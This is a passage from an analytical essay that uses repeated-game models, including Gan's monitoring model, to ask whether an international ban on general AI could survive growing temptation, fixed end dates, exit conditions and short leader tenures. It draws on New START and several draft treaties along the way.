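A treaty could copy the cartel by relaxing its limits in such a year, so that a state would gain less by breaking those that remained. Under MIRI's draft, the technical body can revise the training thresholds. But a cartel can give up a little profit at a time, whereas a ban that lets both sides move toward general AI partly defeats its purpose. Booms also end, but the temptation to build general AI may keep growing.

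### A temptation that grows every year

Suppose the temptation to break out starts at 0.7 in year 0 and grows 20 percent a year, while the yearly gain from restraint stays at 1.5. With δ at 0.9, the future gains from restraint are worth 13.5. The temptation reaches 12.9 in year 16 and 15.5 in year 17, so the ban passes this simple test through year 16. The table gives the last year in which it passes at other growth rates.

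| Yearly growth of the temptation | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 31 | 38 |
| 20% | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| 50% | 1 | 7 | 9 |
| 100% | 1 | 4 | 5 |

Patience helps less here than it did with fixed payoffs. Raising δ from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the value of the future, but the ban lasts only four years longer if the gain from breaking out grows 20 percent a year.

The test is also too generous, because the 13.5 includes gains from cooperating in year 17 and later, when the ban would already have failed. A government that foresaw the failure might leave well before year 16.

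Why the temptation grows matters as much as how fast it grows. In Gan's arithmetic, strategic control is worth 4. If its value, Z, rises for every state, including those that share control peacefully under the ban, the temptation is 0.35Z − 0.7 and the yearly gain from restraint is 0.15Z + 0.9. Both grow with Z, and if δ is at least 0.7, the ban passes the test however large Z becomes.

The result reverses if only states that build general AI receive the extra value. C then stays at 2.5 while both T and R rise. With δ at 0.9, the ban fails once Z passes about 7.7, which is less than double its starting value. If Z is above 9, both states would rather race than keep the ban.

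### A fixed lead that protects less each month

Gan's model focuses on how quickly a breakout succeeds, which also matters. In the model, a leader and a follower six months behind agree to pause for 36 months. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, or learning from the leader's work. Diffusion closes about a tenth of the gap each month and supplies 81 percent of the follower's initial progress.

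If the leader stops and the follower secretly continues, the follower has less and less left to learn from the leader, so it needs 12 months to catch up instead of six. If both stop, the gap stays the same.

The time needed to close that gap shrinks because both countries keep installing chips. Gan assumes that installed computing power doubles every six months and that research speed is proportional to its square root, so research speed doubles every year. A secret program launched in month 24 starts as far behind as one launched in month 0, but its research is four times as fast, so it catches up in 5.74 months.

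The leader's response window, the time it has to detect a breakout and respond, is this catch-up time minus any delay in restarting its own program. An observer who looked only at the two countries' best models would see no change.

### What monitoring must achieve, and what states would pay for it

Let m be the rate at which inspectors would find a secret program, in findings per month, and w the response window in months. The program escapes detection for the whole window with probability e^(−mw), and the violator then gets T. If inspectors find it in time, the other state restarts and both get R. Complying is at least as good as this gamble if

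m ≥ (1/w) × ln[(T − R)/(C − R)]

With the running payoffs, which are Gan's, the logarithm is 0.383. Halving the window therefore doubles the monitoring that deterrence requires.

The states must also be willing to pay for monitoring. In Gan's example, it costs each state 27m, and neither will join if that exceeds its gain from restraint, C − R. So m can be at most 1.5/27, or 0.0556. Both conditions can hold only if the window is at least 6.89 months.

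| Month of the pause | Follower's window (months) | Monitoring needed (m) | Payoff from the pause after paying for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

The window falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9, which Gan gives as the last date at which the states could agree to continue. By month 24, inspectors could still deter a breakout, but both states would rather race, for a payoff of 1.0, than pay for the inspections.

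At the start of this example, inspectors need only a 32 percent chance of finding a secret program within the window to deter a state from starting one. But a state that tried anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. To cut that to 10 percent, each state would have to spend about 5.2 on monitoring, more than three times what it gains from the pause.

Gan then changes the inputs one at a time:

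| Change | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both states do the same amount of safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |

The 31.8-month date depends on the planned end of the pause. After that date, the scheduled restart would come before a breakout could succeed, so the game no longer applies. An indefinite ban has no scheduled restart, so the game would still apply. By Gan's equations, half-price monitoring would become inadequate between months 36 and 37, when the window shrinks to 3.45 months.

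Safety research extends the pause because Gan assumes the research lowers the risk of catastrophe only while both states comply. In the example, the research cuts that risk from 10 to 6.8 percent, which raises C to 2.6. But a violator would keep what it had learned. If the same research also cut the risks of racing by a third, T would rise to 3.5 and R to 1.4. The states would then need a window of 12.6 months, which they do not have even on the first day.

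### Would the other state really restart?

Detection deters a breakout only if the state that discovers it would then prefer racing to waiting (R > S in the running example). Racing wins back a share of strategic control, but it costs more than a pause and raises the risk of catastrophe. In Gan's example, the recovered control is worth 1.2 after allowing for the chance of catastrophe, and the added cost and danger total 0.8, so the threat to restart is credible.

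The injured state's threat to race would not be credible if a race were much more dangerous. With the other inputs unchanged, the state would rather wait once the risk from a two-sided race passed 53 percent. Waiting would leave it worse off than before the violation, but racing would be even worse.

Gan's scenario of technical progress implies an even higher risk, 80 percent, if both countries race from the start. If the game uses that figure, no amount of monitoring can deter a breakout at first. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race more survivable, and after 6.1 months the threat to race in response to a breakout becomes credible. The pause can then hold until month 10.4.

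Making a race less dangerous doesn't necessarily extend the pause. In a milder version of the scenario, a race carries a 28 percent risk and the threat is credible immediately, but the states gain so little from restraint that they will pay for monitoring only through month 0.1.

### Rivals of nearly equal strength

The baseline follower is weak because its own research is worth what 1.7 percent of the leader's computing power would produce. A follower with all of the leader's computing power but still six months behind would catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which is more than the two states would pay for. If monitoring cost half as much, they would need a window of only 3.45 months, so the agreement could at least begin.

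If the two countries start with equal capability, a secret advance immediately puts the violator ahead, and no finite amount of monitoring deters cheating. An agreement is then possible only if a violator needs a substantial lead to gain a decisive advantage. If that lead takes six months of full-speed progress to build, the pause never becomes possible at the baseline cost. If it takes 12 months, the pause can hold until month 12.4, and if it takes 18, until month 22.8.

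Unequal stakes also bring the date forward. If the leader would win 55 percent of strategic control in an open race, the follower gains less from restraint and the date falls from 18.9 to 10.8 months. At 60 percent, it falls to 2.9 months. A treaty that looks safer to the stronger party may therefore fail because the weaker one gets too little from it.

### What Gan's dates leave out

Gan's model covers only one review period. A state that breaks out cannot later stop, hide again or be punished, and the other state can respond only by restarting. The payoffs and the cost of monitoring are illustrative, and inspectors never raise a false alarm. The dates are therefore useful for comparing arrangements, but not for forecasting how long a treaty would last.

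Gan suggests that repeated renewals could make cooperation easier, since states would have more to lose. Renewals could also make victory more valuable. For a patient government that values victory at 10 a year, the earlier limit on the chance of a successful breakout was 0.16. To stay within that limit, inspectors with a 12-month window would need to find a secret program in about six and a half months on average, compared with 31 months in Gan's example. With the window as it stands at month 24, they would need to find it in about three months on average.

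The dates also depend on what counts as winning. Gan treats the follower as having won once it passes the leader's frozen level. But in the same simulation, when a follower starts on the first day and overtakes the waiting leader, the leader still reaches AI better than top human experts first. It restarts after 36 months with far more research capacity and gets there in month 39.6.

Under an indefinite ban, the leader would not rejoin the race on schedule. Even so, Gan's equations imply that an undetected follower would need about four years to finish, and that the leader could restart as late as month 45 and still beat it. By this measure, the window shrinks to 6.89 months only after nearly five years. Gan's dates are therefore right for a government that fears what a rival could do with a temporary lead, but too early for one that fears only that a rival will finish first.

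### How fast computing power and algorithms are improving

Gan assumes that installed chip capacity doubles every six months, which is somewhat faster than recent growth. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity added each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, after much faster growth in 2023. If installed capacity doubled every nine months, the date in Gan's formula for equal rivals would move from 12.4 to 17.1 months, assuming that a decisive lead still takes 12 months at the start. Epoch AI also finds that the record for the largest AI data center has doubled faster, every seven months since August 2024, which matters if a government might openly seize its biggest facility and race.

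Algorithms have improved faster than the chip supply has grown. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) places 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale of capability. It uses families of models trained in the same way to separate the effect of more computation from that of better methods. Its central estimate is that the computation needed for a given capability falls about sixfold each year. Even with no growth in computation, capability would rise by about 0.3 units a year on this scale, compared with a total of 0.55 units a year at the frontier.

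The estimate rests on three families of Llama models and is very uncertain, with a plausible range from no improvement to fiftyfold. At the central rate, holding capability constant would require lowering MIRI's limit of 10^24 operations to about 5 × 10^21 within three years, which is below the draft's lowest reporting threshold.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. At the speed assumed earlier, a hidden facility with 10,000 H100s could perform about 1.3 × 10^26 operations in a year. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out a secret site of that size. A violator would still need the right methods, and the 10^26 figure excludes the experiments developers run before the final training.

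Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the company had supported a threshold of 10^26 operations as a starting point for California's AI law but had recommended a lower threshold of 10^25 since June 2026, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

A violator may not need a new model. Kaplan's post includes three versions of Claude Sonnet that predicted text almost equally well after their initial training. They nevertheless scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), and Kaplan attributes such gains to reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from rewards. States that keep today's models during a ban would therefore have a starting point for a breakout.

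Progress may also be accelerating. OpenAI published a measure of how well its models, after initial training, predict the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that this measure has improved about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Radar Digital notes that tests of the models' broader capabilities do not show a comparable jump, and that researchers disagree about why. AP (2026) reported in November that, according to an independent group's analysis, Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier.

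All these rates come from companies that spend heavily to outdo one another, so they are a poor guide to progress under a ban. Gan's pause halts capability research. If researchers in universities or permitted industries kept finding better methods, the window would shrink faster than it does in Gan's model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, call such unused progress an overhang. They warn that a company that broke a limit on models could quickly return close to the earlier trend. They still favor the limit, because the delay itself has value, but would add restrictions on algorithmic research.

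### What could slow or stop the clock

In Gan's model, the window shrinks only because research capacity grows, so a cap on the number of chips would stop the shrinking. Inspections might have a similar effect without a cap. The model assumes that the follower can use its whole research program in secret, but if inspectors watched every declared chip, a violator could secretly use only its hidden ones, and chip tracking could keep that stockpile from growing.

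Limits on chips would also slow progress in algorithms. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models software progress as depending on researchers' labor and on the computing power for testing their ideas, with exponents of 0.55 and 0.45. In that model, cutting research computing power by 90 percent reduces progress to about 35 percent of its former rate, even if AI systems do as much of the labor as before. Another reason progress would slow is that many new methods help little in small training runs and a great deal in large ones (Davidson, 2026, *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*). Researchers confined to small runs would have trouble telling which of their ideas a violator could use.

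A research ban might therefore considerably delay Gan's date for equal rivals. If progress fell to a tenth on a logarithmic scale, matching the smallest cut in research that Scher expects from criminal penalties, the yearly gain would be about 20 percent instead of sixfold. Treating that gain as extra computing power, with no new chips, moves Gan's date from 12.4 months to a little over six years. This rough calculation suggests that a ban on models alone would be much less durable than one that also restricted chips and research.

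Cheaper monitoring would keep helping only if its cost kept falling. In Gan's baseline, a cost of 27 is low enough at the start, but it would have to fall below 22.5 by month 24 and below 14 by month 36. Later the window roughly halves each year as research capacity doubles, so the cost would have to fall at the same rate. A single invention, such as a reliable power meter, would delay the problem but not remove it.

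Growing fear of catastrophe can help even more, but not at every level. In the table below, a lone race is half as dangerous as a two-sided one, as in the running example, and the risk under the ban stays at 10 percent.

| Perceived risk of a two-sided race | T | R | S | Shortest window at which the ban can hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.45 | 1.3 | 0.65 | 13.1 months |
| 40% | 3.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 6.9 months |
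| 50% | 2.95 | 0.7 | 0.55 | 3.3 months |
| 60% | 2.7 | 0.4 | 0.5 | None, since the rival would not restart |
| 70% | 2.45 | 0.1 | 0.45 | No window needed |

A rise from 40 to 50 percent helps the ban slightly more than halving the cost of monitoring does. But between 56 and 68 percent, a state still gains by cheating alone, because its rival is too afraid of a race to restart. A ban in that range would need some penalty other than a race. Above 68 percent, neither state wants to break out even if nobody would respond.

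## Does a ban with an end date or exit condition unravel?

A fixed end date can make a ban collapse long before the date arrives. Suppose two states with the running payoffs both know that a ban will expire after exactly 20 years. In year 20, there is no later year in which to punish a violation, so the states are back in the one-round game and both race. In year 19, each state knows that a race will follow whatever it does, so a violation brings no further punishment and both race then too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier year, back to the first. Game theorists call this reasoning backward induction and the collapse it predicts unraveling.

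Patience doesn't stop the ban from unravelling, because no step of the argument depends on the discount factor δ. With δ at 0.9, twenty years of restraint would be worth 22 to each state, but the states race for all twenty years and get only 8.8 each. A ban of exactly 100 years unravels in the same way, whereas a ban with no known end can hold with δ as low as 0.32.

The argument holds only if both states know the end date, each is sure that the other reasons the same way, the one-year game has only one equilibrium, and a race follows the ban regardless of how the states behaved during it.

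### How an indefinite ban can unravel

Leaving an end date out of the treaty doesn't stop the ban from unraveling if both governments can work out when it will fail. For example, if the temptation to break the ban grows 20 percent a year and the discount factor δ is 0.9, the temptation exceeds the whole future value of restraint in year 17. From then on, both states race unless they take turns developing, which the ban forbids.

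Complying in year 16 therefore brings a state no later benefit, so both states race that year too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier year, so the ban fails in year 0, even though the temptation then is only 0.7 and the ban had seemed safe for 17 years.

This result depends on both governments being certain of the failure. They might instead face a 10 percent chance each year that the temptation stops growing for good, perhaps because the states cap the number of chips, with no way to restore the ban once a race begins. In the last year that the ban can hold without such a change, its future is worth a tenth of the 13.5 that lasting restraint would bring, or 1.35. The temptation stays below 1.35 through year 3, so the ban lasts at least that long and has a 34 percent chance of becoming permanent. If the yearly chance is 25 percent, the ban holds through year 8 and has a 92 percent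 chance of becoming permanent. Governments can therefore keep a ban going for years while the temptation grows, if they think it may stop growing.

### What can stop the unraveling

An uncertain end date removes the last year from which the argument starts. If the ban has the same chance h of ending each year, the grim-trigger condition becomes

δ(1 − h) ≥ (T − C)/(T − R)

With δ at 0.9, the ban can hold even if h is 64 percent. So a ban that will probably end within two years can be stable under conditions where a ban of exactly 100 years is not. This requires that the ban have no latest possible end date. If governments know it will end by year 30, even without knowing exactly when, the unraveling argument applies, starting from year 30.

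Unraveling also fails in some games that have more than one equilibrium in a single round. Benoit and Krishna proved in 1985 that a long game with a known end can support almost everything that an endless game can, provided each player prefers one of the one-round equilibria to another. The players can save the better equilibrium for the end as a reward and use the worse one as a threat. (With three or more players, the theorem needs a further condition.)

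A trust dilemma is such a game. With T at 2.2 and S at 0.4, mutual restraint is an equilibrium even in the last year, because neither state gains by breaking the ban alone. A race is also an equilibrium. If a breakthrough raised T to 3.5 in the next-to-last year only, a state would gain 1.0 by breaking the ban that year. But it would lose 1.35, with δ at 0.9, if this led to a race instead of restraint in the final year, so it would comply. In the final year, however, a state would gain 0.3 by complying if its rival complied and lose 0.6 if its rival raced. Each state must therefore be at least two-thirds sure that the other will comply, and an approaching expiry may weaken that confidence.

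Doubt about the rival can also help a ban with an end date last. *Rational cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) showed that players may cooperate for a time if they are unsure of each other's options, motives or behavior. Suppose A sees a small chance that B is committed to keeping a ten-year ban until A breaks it, and otherwise expects B to break it at once. By waiting, A risks losing R − S, or 0.4, in the first year for a chance at nine years of mutual restraint, after which A breaks the ban alone in the tenth. With δ at 0.9, the gamble is worthwhile if A sees about a 5 percent chance that B is committed. If both states have that much doubt, neither can be certain to race in the first year, because the other would then prefer to wait. A tempted state also has a reason to behave like a committed one until near the end.

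### Fixed endings in the laboratory

Dal Bó (2005), in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, tested whether a known last round affects cooperation independently of the game's length. In the experiment, 390 UCLA students played prisoner's dilemmas for money. In some sessions, a die roll after each round gave the game a three-in-four chance of continuing, so its expected length was four rounds. In others, the players knew that the game had exactly four rounds. The table shows the percentage who cooperated, excluding each player's first three games.

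| Round | Random ending | Known ending |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46 | 35 |
| 2 | 41 | 22 |
| 3 | 39 | 19 |
| 4 | 35 | 11 |

Both groups expected the same number of rounds at the start, so the gap in round 1 comes from one group knowing when the game would end. By round 4 of the fixed games, cooperation had fallen almost to the 10 percent that Dal Bó found in single-round games. Still, a third of the players in the fixed games cooperated in round 1, although backward induction predicts no cooperation.

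Cooperation might unravel as people gain practice. Earlier experiments had conflicting results, so *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017) reanalyzed five of them, with 340 participants, and added a new one at New York University. In the new experiment, each student played 20 or 30 games with a known length of four or eight rounds. The payoffs were either "easy" or "difficult", and the difficult ones had a larger temptation to defect and a larger loss from cooperating alone.

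The researchers also calculated how confident a player must be that the other player will cooperate until betrayed before it makes sense to do the same rather than always defect. The table lists this threshold and the percentage who cooperated for each version.

| Game | Confidence needed | First round, games 1–15 | First round, games 16–30 | Last round, games 16–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult, 4 rounds | 100% | 29 | 20 | 3 |
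| Difficult, 8 rounds | 41% | 49 | 57 | 4 |
| Easy, 4 rounds | 41% | 49 | 45 | 4 |
| Easy, 8 rounds | 19% | 80 | 88 | 3 |

Two of the games require the same confidence although one is twice as long, and players began both with similar levels of cooperation. So a longer game seems to help because players have more to gain, not because they find it hard to reason back through more rounds.

Cooperation did unravel, but slowly. Players in the easy eight-round game increasingly cooperated up to a chosen round and defected from then on. Among pairs that got past round 1, the most common round for the first defection became about one round earlier with every ten games played. When Embrey and colleagues simulated many more games, first-round cooperation in the easy eight-round version could stay above 80 percent, while in the other three versions it soon fell below 10 percent.

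By the same formula, a five-year ban with the running payoffs would require only 7 percent confidence, less than any of these games requires. That makes an immediate collapse look unlikely, but the last years would still be at risk. In the easy eight-round game, cooperation dropped after round six in early games and after round four or five in later ones. Governments would play only once, so they couldn't learn from repeated games to defect earlier, but they employ people who can work out the backward induction in advance. Embrey and colleagues cite an experiment by Friedman and Oprea (2012), who concluded that backward induction loses its force when players can react quickly. Fast detection would therefore be especially valuable near an expiry date.

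### How New START ended

New START is a recent, real example of a treaty with an end date. It limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each. It took effect in February 2011 for ten years and allowed one five-year extension, which the two presidents agreed to in early 2021. After that, both governments knew the limits would lapse on February 5, 2026, unless they negotiated a new agreement.

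Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023 and stopped sending data about its forces, and the United States responded in kind. The treaty's limits mostly held. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, the US State Department found no large-scale Russian activity above the limits, though Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024.

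In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to observe New START's limits for another year. Trump said it sounded like a good idea, but Russia said it never received a formal response, according to Arise News' *Russia, US No Longer Bound by Nuclear Arms Reduction Treaty*. By January Trump was saying "If it expires, it expires", according to Sasipornkarn (2026) in *Trump says new nuclear treaty needed to replace New START*. The US had also prepared for the treaty's end with a July 2025 law that provided $62 million for work such as reopening submarine missile tubes, to begin after March 1, 2026, less than a month after the treaty's last day.

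Days after New START expired, Lewis and Stein described a reported handshake deal in which the United States and Russia would do nothing drastic for six months while they talked (*(Just Like) New START is Over*, 2026). When the six months were up, no dialogue was under way (Kommersant, *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). In late September the Kremlin complained that negotiations should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026). Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen in November and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but set no timetable and announced no plans for arms-control talks (Reuters, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026).

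The treaty's last years aren't strong evidence for or against unraveling. The data exchanges collapsed three years before the end, but Moscow blamed American support for Ukraine, not the approaching date. The warhead limits roughly held until the last day, when neither side had had much to gain by breaking them early. Both had planned their modernization programs around the limits, and a few hundred more warheads would hardly have changed the balance between two arsenals of that size. If T was no higher than C, the theory doesn't predict unraveling. It is also harder to tell what has happened since February, now that neither side shares data.

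The episode does illustrate that an end date changes what a government must do to escape a treaty's limits. The United States could end New START by letting it expire, whereas leaving a treaty of unlimited duration requires a decision to withdraw. Governments do sometimes withdraw. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles had no end date, but the United States left it in 2019, citing Russian violations.

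### A ban that lasts until development is safe

Proposals to prohibit superintelligence usually include an exit condition instead of an end date. The Statement on Superintelligence, a public call from autumn 2025, would keep its prohibition until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably", along with strong public support. MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026), would similarly stop development until it can proceed without the risks of extinction, geopolitical instability and malicious use. Another version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* from If Anyone Builds It, has unlimited duration, but its preamble refers to preventing superintelligence "under present conditions".

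Since nobody knows when such a condition will be met, it works like an uncertain end date, at least at first. The protection from that uncertainty weakens as the condition comes closer to being met. With δ at 0.9 and a race expected afterward, a state stops complying once it sees more than a 64 percent chance that the ban will end within the year. If both governments can foresee that moment, compliance can unravel in the years before it too. Published progress on safety could therefore undermine the ban by signaling that its end is near. The same progress makes racing alone less dangerous, so the temptation to defect rises as the ban's expected remaining time falls.

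An exit condition also needs someone to decide when it has been met. "Broad scientific consensus" does not specify who would decide, and a government might fund or promote the scientists whose conclusions suit it. States that expect to lead once development restarts have reason to find the technology safe early, while those that expect to trail have reason to keep finding problems.

The two draft treaties set different rules for changing the ban. Under MIRI's version, fundamental changes need the consensus of the Executive Council, so either the United States or China could keep the ban in place. The If Anyone Builds It version lets any party block an amendment, but a majority vote of a 15-member council could raise the limits on training. Six votes would be enough if only ten members, the minimum, voted. Governments could therefore relax the ban considerably without declaring that its purpose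 had been met.

A state frustrated by the veto can withdraw on 12 months' notice, which gives the ban a known last year. The other parties would have reason to start preparing at once. The drafts try to make withdrawal unrewarding. The If Anyone Builds It draft requires the departing state to disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment or ship them to approved custody, with inspectors overseeing either process. After it leaves, other states may still use force against any attempt to build superintelligence. These terms help only if the departing state cooperates, and a state that intends to race might skip the notice.

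### Making the restart less of a race

Plan A, which the AI Futures Project announced in *AI 2040* in July 2026, includes a pause with a planned end. The group presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. The United States and China would delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 and pause frontier development for the last five of those years. The pause could continue indefinitely if nobody had solved alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), according to a summary by Rodriguez and Cox (2026) of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project.

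The case for planning a restart rests on doubt that any treaty can last. In *Executive summary*, a digest of the plan, hardlyworking1 explains that the START treaties fell apart after about thirty years. If an AI ban also fell apart, the race would resume in worse conditions, so an earlier, orderly restart would be better.

But a scheduled restart gives each side something to prepare for. During the pause, a government could build power stations, train engineers and plan its first large training run, much as Washington funded its submarine work before New START expired. If most of the benefit goes to whoever moves first, a state that waits for January 2040 loses to one that starts in December 2039, so its rival has a reason to start in November. In Gan's model, this unraveling is limited because a breakout that begins too late gains nothing before the scheduled restart. Preparation by each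 side shortens the final period in which it is too late to gain from breaking out.

Unraveling depends on a race following the ban no matter how the states behaved. The terms of the restart can change that. Let G be the yearly payoff from an orderly restart, which is open only to states that kept the ban, and let a violation lead to a race instead. A state then complies even in the last year if

δ(G − R)/(1 − δ) ≥ T − C

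When δ is 0.9, G needs to be only 1.08, barely above the 1.0 from a race, but when δ is 0.5 it needs to be 1.7. G must also be higher if the orderly phase is short. If superintelligence arrives two years after the restart and settles everything, a government with δ at 0.9 needs a G of about 1.41 in those two years.

An orderly restart must itself be worth keeping to, or the promise of it will not deter anyone. That depends largely on how much a state gains by getting ahead, and several kinds of terms could reduce the gain:

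- The states could share their research, as Plan A would have them do, so that neither begins with secret methods.
- They could raise the limits in small steps and take each step only after inspectors confirm that both sides stopped at the last one.
- They could make a violator start late. If G is 1.5 and a violator must sit out the first year at 0.6, it loses 0.81 with δ at 0.9, which is more than the 0.7 it gained by cheating. Its rival would have no wish to waive the delay.

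Shared research has a drawback if the restart fails, because both states would enter the race with the best methods available. A late start also works only if the violator accepts it, and a state that had already gained a decisive lead from its breakout would not accept it.

A veto over lifting the ban could help the weaker state obtain such terms, since the leading state could not legally resume without its consent. None of these terms requires a date, so the parties to an indefinite ban could agree on them at the outset and leave the timing of the restart open. A government considering a violation would then risk losing an orderly restart, and it could not plan around the ban's last year because it would not know when that was.

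## How patient are governments whose leaders soon leave office?

Leaders decide whether a state keeps a ban, and most of them hold office for only a few years. The discount factor δ alone does not include the chance that a leader will leave office before a payoff arrives. A leader who expects to leave soon may be much less patient than is good for the country.

Let s be the chance that a leader survives each further year in office. Let w, between 0 and 1, be the weight that the leader gives to the country's payoffs after leaving. A leader with w at 1 cares about the country just as much out of office as in it, and a leader with w at 0 doesn't care at all what happens afterward. A payoff k years away then counts as

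δᵏ[sᵏ + w(1 − sᵏ)]

since the leader will still be in office with probability sᵏ. Adding these weights over all future years gives a multiplier, M, which turns a yearly gain that starts next year into its value today:

M = (1 − w)δs/(1 − δs) + wδ/(1 − δ)

With a discount factor δ of 0.95, the multiplier M (the present value of one unit in every future period) is 19 for a state that never changes hands. It is 6.3 for a leader who has a 0.8 chance of staying in office each period (s) and gives payoffs after leaving office 0.2 times the weight of payoffs in office (w). If w is zero, M is 3.2. The effective discount factor, M/(1 + M), is the constant discount factor that would give the same multiplier.

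The threat of an endless race keeps a leader in the ban if T − C ≤ M(C − R). In the running example, M only needs to reach 0.47, so even a leader whose w is zero complies if the yearly chance of surviving in office is at least 34 percent. Short tenure weakens the incentive to comply more when the temptation is larger than 0.7 or violations are hard to detect.

| | State that never changes hands | Leader with w = 0.2 | Leader with w = 0 |
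|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier (M) | 19 | 6.3 | 3.2 |
| Effective discount factor | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| Largest temptation that a race deters | 28.5 | 9.5 | 4.8 |
| Last year the ban passes if the temptation grows 20% a year | 20 | 14 | 10 |
| Lowest yearly chance of detection, without false alarms | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.15 |

A leader who is certain to leave next year has a multiplier of only 19w. In the running example, a w of 2.5 percent is still enough for compliance. But if w is zero, no later punishment matters to the leader. A rival that expects this has reason to race first, so the end of a term can unravel a ban just as a fixed expiry date can.

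### Are autocrats more patient?

*Introducing Archigos*, by Goemans, Gleditsch and Chiozza, describes a dataset of the leaders of 188 countries from 1875 to 2004. Half of the leaders lasted less than 729 days, or about two years. The mean was 1,523 days, or about four years, because a few stayed for decades. If s, the chance that a leader stays in office another year, were a constant 0.8, the median would be about three years and the mean four and a half, so this value overstates how long the typical leader lasts.

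*The Half-life of Leaders and the Half-life of Regimes* (2012) combines an extended version of these data with a classification of political systems. Under competitive elections, half of all leaders leave office within about two years, compared with about 12 years for absolute monarchs. Where a small elite chooses the leader, as in one-party communist states, the half-life is roughly three years. The table converts these half-lives into multipliers, using δ = 0.95.

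| How leaders come to power | Half-life in office | s | M if w = 0 | M if w = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive elections | 2 years | 0.71 | 2.0 | 5.4 |
| Choice by a small elite | 3 years | 0.79 | 3.1 | 6.3 |
| Absolute monarchy | 12 years | 0.94 | 8.7 | 10.7 |

So the claim is right about kings, but leaders chosen by a ruling party have only slightly longer time horizons than elected ones. Individual leaders can differ greatly from the average. Xi Jinping, for example, has led China's Communist Party since 2012, while Donald Trump must leave office in January 2029.

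Leaders can also make up for a short tenure by caring about what happens after they leave office. An elected leader whose time in office has a half-life of two years, and who gives 39 percent weight to the years after leaving, is as patient as a monarch who gives no weight to the years after their own reign.

How much a leader values the country's later payoffs probably depends on how they expect to leave office. Goemans and colleagues found that 93 percent of leaders who left through regular procedures avoided exile, prison and death in the following year, compared with only 19 percent of those whom domestic opponents removed irregularly, usually by force. A leader who expects to flee or die after losing power has little reason to value those later payoffs and a strong reason to do whatever prolongs their rule.

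In *Which Way Out?*, Goemans (2008) finds that international conflict hardly changes a leader's risk of leaving through regular procedures but significantly changes the risk of irregular removal. He concludes that only leaders who fear irregular removal have reason to start a conflict to stay in power. A breakout might tempt them for the same reason, since controlling general AI might let a government overpower its opponents at home.

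Suppose that holding office is worth Z a year to a leader, apart from the country's payoffs, and that the leader cares fully about the country both in and out of office. If general AI would raise the yearly chance of survival in office from 0.8 to 0.95, the future value of office would rise from 3.2Z to 9.3Z. That gain would outweigh the loss from an endless race if Z exceeded about 4.6, nearly twice what the whole country gets each year from the ban. Most elected leaders presumably don't value office that highly, but a leader who expects prison or execution after losing it might.

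### When elections discipline leaders

*Policymakers' horizon and the sustainability of international cooperation* (Conconi and Sahuguet, 2009) shows that cooperation can be easier to sustain between policymakers who serve limited but renewable terms than between policymakers who live and rule forever, because the hope of re-election disciplines them. An earlier version, *Re-election Incentives and the Sustainability of International Cooperation* (Sahuguet and Conconi), finds that the efficient form of cooperation lasts only if policymakers can win another term.

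Conconi, Sahuguet and Zanardi (2017), in *Electoral Incentives, Term Limits, and the Sustainability of Peace*, apply the idea to war, which they model as a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Leaders enjoy holding office and also care about what happens to their country, whether or not they are in power. In the best case for peace, voters always re-elect a leader who keeps the peace and always dismiss one who breaks it. In the notation used here, the leader then keeps the peace if

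δ ≥ (T − C)/(T − R + Z)

With the running payoffs and Z at 1, the threshold is 0.22, compared with 0.32 for a state without elections. In the model, an autocrat never loses office, and an elected leader in a last permitted term always does. Neither can change this by behaving well, so the threshold for both is 0.32.

The model matches what the same economists had found in data on 177 countries since 1816. Pairs of democracies whose leaders could run for re-election fought each other less than other pairs. If either leader faced a binding term limit, the pair was as prone to conflict as a pair that included an autocracy. Where leaders could serve two terms, conflict was more likely in the second term.

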